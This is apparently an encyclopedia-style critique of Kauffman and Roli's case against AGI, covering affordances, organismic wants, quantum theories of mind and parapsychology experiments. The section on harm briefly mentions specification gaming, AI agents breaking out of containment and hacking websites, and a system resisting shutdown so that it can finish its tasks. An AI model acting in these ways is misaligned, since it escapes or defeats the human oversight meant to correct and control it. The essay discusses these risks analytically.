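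Their prediction about artificial life is easier to test. In the simulation Avida, digital organisms reproduce, mutate and compete for resources, and some have become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues report that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity, and they predict that no algorithm will produce truly open-ended evolution. A simulation that kept generating new kinds of organism for as long as it ran would be evidence against them, unless they attributed everything it produced to its starting rules. The failures so far support their prediction, but the small size of simulated worlds compared with the Earth may also explain them.

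A fair test of improvisation would give people and machines the same unfamiliar objects, goal and time limit, on tasks written after the machines were trained. If the machines did as well as the people, Kauffman and Roli could still deny that the machines had found anything new in their sense of the word. But then matching people at improvisation would not require finding new uses in that sense, which would contradict a premise of their argument against AGI.

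Kauffman and Roli nearly concede this when they discuss the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who had argued since the 1950s that organisms are not entirely algorithmic. They accept that algorithms might model most of what an organism does, and that a modeller can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. They compare the remaining gaps to the statements that number theory cannot settle, of which the relevant ones are "exceedingly rare in practice". If a machine's gaps were that rare, few people would notice them.

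### Why machines would want nothing

Roli and colleagues argue that AI systems can't find new uses because they don't want anything. Their account of wanting starts with how organisms are organized. Enzymes speed up the reactions in a cell, and the cell uses the products of those reactions to make more enzymes. Blood vessels carry the nutrients that keep the vessels alive. The parts sustain the whole and exist because of it. An organism that can also regulate its boundary with the outside world can respond to what is good or bad for it, and this is where they place the transition "from matter to mattering".

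A computer does not make its own chips, and a program does not repair the machine it runs on. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else, even when its task is as general as completing text.

The 2022 paper also argues that AI systems differ from organisms because their inputs entirely determine their outputs, and none of their actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". This is a poor description of a language model. Its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, preserve the effects of its past, and the text of the current conversation serves as a shorter-term memory. Two models with different training can answer the same question differently. The authors could reply that engineers arranged this history, whereas an organism builds and rebuilds itself, but then the difference would be self-maintenance rather than memory.

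Self-maintenance may well explain how wants first arose, but that doesn't mean every goal has to serve it. Jaeger acknowledges that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their relatives and that some people end their own lives. A goal that comes from outside can also still be a goal. Bacteria didn't choose to seek food, but natural selection left them with mechanisms that make them swim toward it.

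### Harm without wants

Roli and colleagues consider fears that AGI threatens humanity's existence "greatly exaggerated". They argue that machines want nothing, and so will not want to replace people, at least while they run on algorithms. They do think AI can do harm, and they call for urgent regulation. They worry about narrow systems that change society and weaken people's control over their own lives. They expect the killer to be Facebook rather than Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Jaeger also wants policy to focus on narrow AI.

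The authors are more worried about machines built from living cells, which might escape the limits of algorithms. They describe themselves as "curious (and also apprehensive)" about this work. They write that an AGI that chose its own goals would "by definition" not share human interests, and that people might be unable to control it. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. The worry about control is reasonable, but "by definition" is too strong, because people also choose their own goals and many of those goals suit other people.

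A thing can do harm without wanting anything in Kauffman and Roli's sense. A virus has no metabolism and does not repair itself, so by their standard it has no wants, yet viruses have killed millions of people. A chess program has no wants by that standard either, but it will take its opponent's queen if that helps it win. How dangerous an AI system is depends on what its actions cause and whether people can foresee and stop them.

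The steps an AI system takes toward a goal may be difficult to foresee. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) discusses Vinge's Principle, that a less intelligent observer cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent system, even if the observer can predict the outcome. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win, but not which moves it will make. If the goal is badly chosen, some unforeseen steps may be harmful, whether or not the goal matters to the system. Specification gaming is a mild example. Aaronson recalls that sceptics used to name more serious warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and he thinks these have now appeared.

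The argument about wants makes it less likely that an AI system would resist being switched off out of a drive to survive. Natural selection gave organisms that drive, and a program does not get it merely by running. The system could still resist because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off.

How dangerous such a program would be depends on how well it could deal with obstacles nobody had prepared it for. If programs could not find new uses for things, people could contain them more easily, and Roli and colleagues would have a good reason to worry less about AGI. But that reason would depend on their claim about affordances, and it would hold whether or not machines want anything.

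## The quantum mind and the experiments offered for it

Kauffman's interest in a quantum mind grew out of his worry that the mind could have no effect if the brain were classical. Classical physics is causally closed, meaning that physical causes are enough to produce every physical event. The mind would then be at best epiphenomenal, accompanying what the body does without influencing it. Kauffman called this the "Stalemate". Kauffman and Radin add that a mind without effects would bring no advantage, so natural selection could not have built it up from simple beginnings.

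Both arguments assume that the mind is something other than the brain's physical activity, which many philosophers deny. If a decision to stand up is a pattern of activity in nerve cells, then the decision moves the legs, and natural selection can act on it. In the same way, a chess program's evaluation of a position determines its move, even though the computer's operation is entirely physical. Kauffman could object that this leaves out what deciding feels like, but a quantum account of the brain leaves that out too until someone explains why a quantum event should feel like anything. Kauffman and Radin concede that their proposal does not solve the hard problem.

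Kauffman also wants free will to be more than chance. In 2014 he appealed to entangled particles, where measuring one changes the odds for the others. In the extreme case, the first outcome fixes all the rest, and he concluded that such a set of outcomes isn't merely random. But the first outcome is still random, and nothing makes it or the others match what the person wants.

Kauffman and Radin propose that a mind can change the probabilities of measurement outcomes by "bending the Born rule", the rule that gives those probabilities. This would let the will affect what happens, but it departs from standard quantum theory, so it needs experimental support.

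### The poised realm

A quantum mind also needs quantum states that survive in warm, wet tissue. As a system interacts with its surroundings, it undergoes decoherence, the loss of observable quantum behaviour. Kauffman, the physicist Gábor Vattay and Samuli Niiranen proposed that some matter can also recohere, or regain that behaviour, and so hover between quantum and classical behaviour. They called this regime the poised realm and obtained US patent 8849580 on uses of such systems.

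They describe the realm with two axes, one running from quantum to classical behaviour and the other from order through a critical point to chaos. A packet of energy stays near where it started in the ordered region, as charge does in an insulator, and spreads through the whole system in the chaotic region, as in a metal. They expected a packet at the critical point to decohere slowly and be able to travel.

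Vattay, Kauffman and Niiranen (2012), in *Quantum biology on the edge of quantum chaos*, tested the idea in a simulated ring of 25 light-absorbing molecules. Coherence fell exponentially on the chaotic side. At the critical point and on the ordered side it followed a power law, which has a longer tail. They report a 60-fold gain in coherence time, but they get that figure by comparing the critical point with a setting deep in the ordered region, where energy barely moves. The coherence time at the critical point was 266 in the model's units, compared with 182 to 248 on the chaotic side.

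They also compared the model with measurements on a light-harvesting complex from bacteria, and found that the modelled and measured curves declined at a similar rate. The comparison used arbitrary time units, so it gives the model modest support. Whether coherence helps photosynthesis at all is also in doubt. Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, note that molecular vibrations can imitate the signature of coherence.

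In the later *Quantum Criticality at the Origin of Life* (2015), Vattay, Salahub and colleagues, including Kauffman, studied biological molecules. They calculated the electron energy levels of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The spacing of the levels matched the critical pattern to within 3%, as did the spacing in several other molecules, while silk and DNA looked like insulators. The atomic positions came from experiments, but the energy levels came from an approximate calculation. Neither study measured a quantum state in a brain.

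Recoherence is less helpful than it sounds because, in the 2012 model, a new photon puts the ring back into a pure quantum state but does not recover the old one. Kauffman also cites quantum error correction, which does recover a state, but engineers achieve it with extra particles and precisely chosen operations.

A trans-Turing system would work in the poised realm, taking in and giving out quantum, classical and intermediate signals. It would keep running, whereas a quantum computer stops when someone reads its answer. Kauffman and Roli call the behaviour of such systems "largely unknown" and give no example of a task that one could do but an algorithm could not. Vattay and colleagues calculated the behaviour of their ring on an ordinary computer, so an algorithm could handle it even though the ring was in the poised realm.

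### How long quantum states last in a brain

The best-known estimate of how long a quantum superposition could last in the brain comes from Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides at once. Collisions with other ions or water molecules would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while thoughts take between a hundredth of a second and a second.

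Tegmark also considered microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, where Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff locate quantum computation. He calculated that superpositions there would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied that he had analysed the wrong model. In their model, the positions of a protein's two superposed states differ by about the width of an atomic nucleus, millions of times less than Tegmark assumed. They calculated that the superpositions would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and up to a tenth of a second if ordered water and gel shield the tubes. They agreed with Tegmark that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely.

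These figures for microtubules span twelve orders of magnitude. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) attributes the spread to disputed assumptions about microscopic details. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, found Penrose and Hameroff's model incompatible with decoherence but did not rule out other kinds of quantum brain.

Tegmark assumed that the surroundings have no memory, so that each jolt is independent of the last. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, drops that assumption. The decoherence time is then the square root of the product of Tegmark's time and the memory time of the surroundings. Dewan concludes that neurons remain classical but that nobody can exclude quantum effects in microtubules on these grounds alone. Even then, a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹¹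 seconds if its surroundings had a memory of a billionth of a second, which is at least ten thousand times that of water. For the superposition to last a thousandth of a second, the surroundings would need a memory of about four months.

Kauffman and Roli also cite the physicist Matthew Fisher, who estimated that the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms stay coherent for about a second in solution and for more than a day inside a particular calcium phosphate cluster. Long-lived quantum states in the brain are therefore possible in theory. But the cases Gassab and colleagues consider most mature are hydrogen transfer in enzymes and the magnetic sense of animals, neither of which involves thought.

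Tegmark argued that even a well-protected quantum system would lose its coherence as soon as it communicated with neurons to produce experience. This doesn't refute every quantum theory of mind. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, describes a theory in which decoherence plays a constructive part. Kauffman and Roli, however, want the brain to be entangled with the world, and entanglement with the surroundings causes decoherence. The brain can easily become entangled this way, but it then behaves like a classical system in one of several possible states, and interference becomes practically impossible to observe.

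### Collapse as experience

In the 2023 proposal, the mind collapses "a vast, entangled superposition" of the brain and the world, and then feels it as a quale. The proposal relies on Heisenberg's division between potentia and actuals, which Kauffman and Radin say explains five puzzles of quantum theory, including why measuring one entangled particle immediately changes the odds for another far away. That may be a reason to favor the interpretation, but rival interpretations fit the same measurements. Kauffman openly assumes that two of them are wrong: the many-worlds view, in which every outcome happens, and David Bohm's, in which particles always have definite positions.

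If minds bring about measurement, it is hard to see how anything became definite before minds existed. Kauffman and Radin call this "a deep difficulty" and suggest that quantum particles may measure one another, which leads them towards panpsychism. The difficulty is greater in the journal version, *Quantum aspects of the brain-mind relationship* (2022), because its abstract requires an observer's mind to register the measurement.

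Kauffman and Roli give four reasons for linking collapse to qualia. The first is David Chalmers's observation that nobody experiences a superposition. This fits their view, but a thermometer never displays a superposition of two temperatures either, and decoherence explains why without assuming that the thermometer has a mind.

They also argue that insight and collapse are both non-deductive, but this connects them only weakly, as the coin toss showed. The third consideration, missing from the first version, is that experience comes as a whole. Someone who sees a yellow triangle and a blue square does not mix up which colour goes with which shape, even if different parts of the brain process colour and shape. Kauffman and Roli think entanglement could unite the parts, because measurements on entangled particles have correlated outcomes. Nerve fibres, which anatomists can trace, also correlate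 activity in different parts of the brain, and nobody has shown that the brain needs a further kind of correlation to unify experience.

The fourth consideration is the most important for their theory. Unconscious organisms find new uses only by chance, whereas people quickly complete several steps of jury-rigging. Kauffman and Roli infer that qualia must reveal the useful possibilities. But under the ordinary rules of quantum mechanics, collapse picks an outcome at random, without favouring the one in which the engine block cracks the coconut. If the mind changes the odds to favour that outcome, it must already be able to tell which outcome is useful, which is the ability the theory is meant to explain.

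Kauffman and Roli ask how to test the link between consciousness and quantum measurement. In 2014, Kauffman had suggested breeding fruit flies that pass out at ever lower doses of ether, finding the proteins that have changed, and checking whether those proteins have stopped making some quantum measurement. He admitted he did not know which measurement to look for.

People who reject the quantum proposal need not think that computers are conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, doubts machine consciousness on biological grounds that do not rely on quantum mechanics.

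### Would a quantum mind find new uses?

Even if the brain worked as a quantum computer, it could not compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one by tracking the number attached to each combination of outcomes. For 50 two-state particles this means about 10¹⁵ numbers, so the simulation may be too slow to be practical, but it gives the same probabilities. A quantum brain might therefore be faster than a classical one at some tasks, but it would still be subject to the limit that Kauffman and Roli place on computers. They hope that trans-Turing systems can escape this limit, but nobody has demonstrated what such systems can do.

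Kauffman and Roli's rejection of set theory for affordances raises a further problem. They say that without it they also lose equations, the complex numbers and limits. Yet they recommend extending models of the brain to Hilbert space, the space of vectors in which quantum theory describes states. Its coordinates are usually complex numbers, and limits must exist in it. They could reply that the mathematics describes the brain and not the affordances, but then they can't reject classical models of the brain merely because affordances can't be described mathematically.

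Quantum possibilities also differ from the possibilities that interest Kauffman and Roli. To write down a superposition, a physicist must first specify the possible outcomes, such as spin up and spin down. The physicist can't predict which one will occur, but the list is complete before the measurement. Kauffman and Roli claim that the uses of a screwdriver are "unprestatable", meaning they cannot be listed in advance. If they are right, a superposition models those uses no better than a classical list does.

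### Random numbers and world events

Kauffman and Roli offer experiments as separate support for a quantum mind. The highest statistical significance they cite, 7.3 sigma, comes from a network of random number generators that researchers began installing in cities around the world in 1998. Each device adds up 200 random bits every second. The researchers chose events that draw mass attention, such as disasters, elections and celebrity funerals, and tested whether the outputs varied unusually during them. By 2015 they had covered 500 events. Kauffman and Radin put the probability of getting the 7.3 sigma result by chance at about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

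In 2014 Kauffman wrote of claims like these, "I cannot attest to this." Later he and Radin reported that a third party had checked the data and the analyses. For this they cite a 2011 article by Roger Nelson and Peter Bancel, who also wrote the account of the experiment's methods. The article appeared four years before the last event.

A sigma value measures how unlikely a result would be by chance alone if every assumption of the analysis held, but it doesn't test those assumptions. A result of 7.3 sigma over 500 events averages only about a third of a sigma per event, so a small, consistent bias could produce it. Much depends on whether the researchers fixed each event and its time window before looking at the data, as Kauffman and Radin say they did.

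Bancel later examined the full project in *Searching for Global Consciousness* (2017). He accepted that the result was far from chance but concluded that the data did not support global consciousness. He thought they better fitted a goal-directed psychic effect linked to the people involved in the experiment. Even this interpretation, which accepts a psychic effect, does not take the 7.3 sigma result as showing that the attention of millions of people disturbs random devices.

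In other experiments, people tried to influence random number generators by will alone. Kauffman and Radin describe a 2006 analysis of 380 such studies. Three of the studies contained over 210 times as much data as the other 377 combined, and their result was the opposite of what the participants intended. The analysts attributed the positive results in the other studies to selective reporting, in which successful studies are more likely to be published. Radin and others dispute their model. Kauffman and Radin count the reversed result as further evidence of an anomaly, but if a deviation in either direction counts as success, the experiments hardly test whether people can influence the generators as they intend.

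### Telepathy and precognition

The first version of the consciousness paper put the evidence for telepathy and precognition "above 6 sigma". In the usual telepathy experiment, a receiver relaxes with halved ping-pong balls over their eyes and noise in their headphones, while a sender elsewhere concentrates on a picture. The receiver then tries to pick that picture from a set of four. Kauffman and Radin report 1,188 correct choices in 3,885 sessions, or 30.6% compared with the 25% expected by chance, a difference of about 8 sigma.

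For precognition, they cite a combined analysis of 90 experiments modelled on work by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who ran familiar tests in reverse order. For example, participants chose which of two pictures they liked more before the computer exposed them to one. The analysis gave 6.4 sigma, or 4.2 without Bem's own experiments.

Combining many small studies shrinks random error but can preserve a bias they share. A large study with a plan fixed in advance is a better check. Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published one in 2023, the Transparent Psi Project, which researchers on both sides of the debate helped to design. It repeated an experiment in which Bem's participants had guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time. In 37,836 new trials, participants were right 49.89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

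Even if telepathy were real, it would not support a quantum mind in the way Kauffman and Roli suggest. They write that entanglement "allows telepathy between entangled minds". In standard quantum theory, nothing a person does to one entangled particle changes the overall statistics of measurements on the other. The correlation between the two sets of results appears only when someone compares them by ordinary means. A sender therefore cannot use entanglement to transmit a picture, and reliable telepathy would point to unknown physics.

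### The double slit

The experiments most relevant to collapse pass light through two slits to form a pattern of bright and dark bands. Information about which slit the light took weakens the bands. Participants alternately direct their attention towards the apparatus and away from it, and the researchers compare the patterns. Kauffman and Radin count 28 experiments from four laboratories, and 11 of the experiments gave a result that chance alone should produce at most 5% of the time.

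Kauffman and Roli describe the combined result as 5.2 sigma, or one in 50 million. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a deviation that large in one direction is about one in 10 million. Kauffman and Radin give a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million, which agrees with a direct calculation from 11 successes in 28. Kauffman and Roli may have got 50 million by converting 5 × 10⁻⁸ incorrectly.

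The calculation assumes that each experiment had a 5% chance of a false positive. If faults in the equipment or the analysis raised that chance to 20%, 11 or more of the 28 experiments would give false positives about one time in 67. Unpublished failures would weaken the result further.

Nicolas Tremblay found a fault of this kind in a two-year online experiment by Radin's group. In his *Independent re-analysis of alleged mind-matter interaction in double-slit experimental data* (2019), he showed that the experiment's method of trimming extreme values produced too many false positives. Kauffman and Radin mention only that he confirmed the reported results and then lost statistical power by analysing each year separately.

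Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried commissioned Radin to repeat the experiment under a stricter protocol, with 10,000 trials and sham sessions in which nobody took part. They reported in 2019 that the study had not confirmed the original effect and that one sham condition had produced a significant result. Radin and colleagues replied in 2020 that the critics should have corrected for the number of tests, as the protocol required, since one of several tests can easily look significant by chance. This is a reasonable defence against the sham result, but the study still did not confirm the original effect.

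In the first version of their paper, Kauffman and Roli called the double-slit evidence "not yet strong enough". They dropped that phrase from the published version but still wrote "if more fully confirmed". If other laboratories confirmed the effect, it would show that attention can influence light. Further experiments would have to show that the brain does this by quantum means, or that anyone feels the outcome as a quale.
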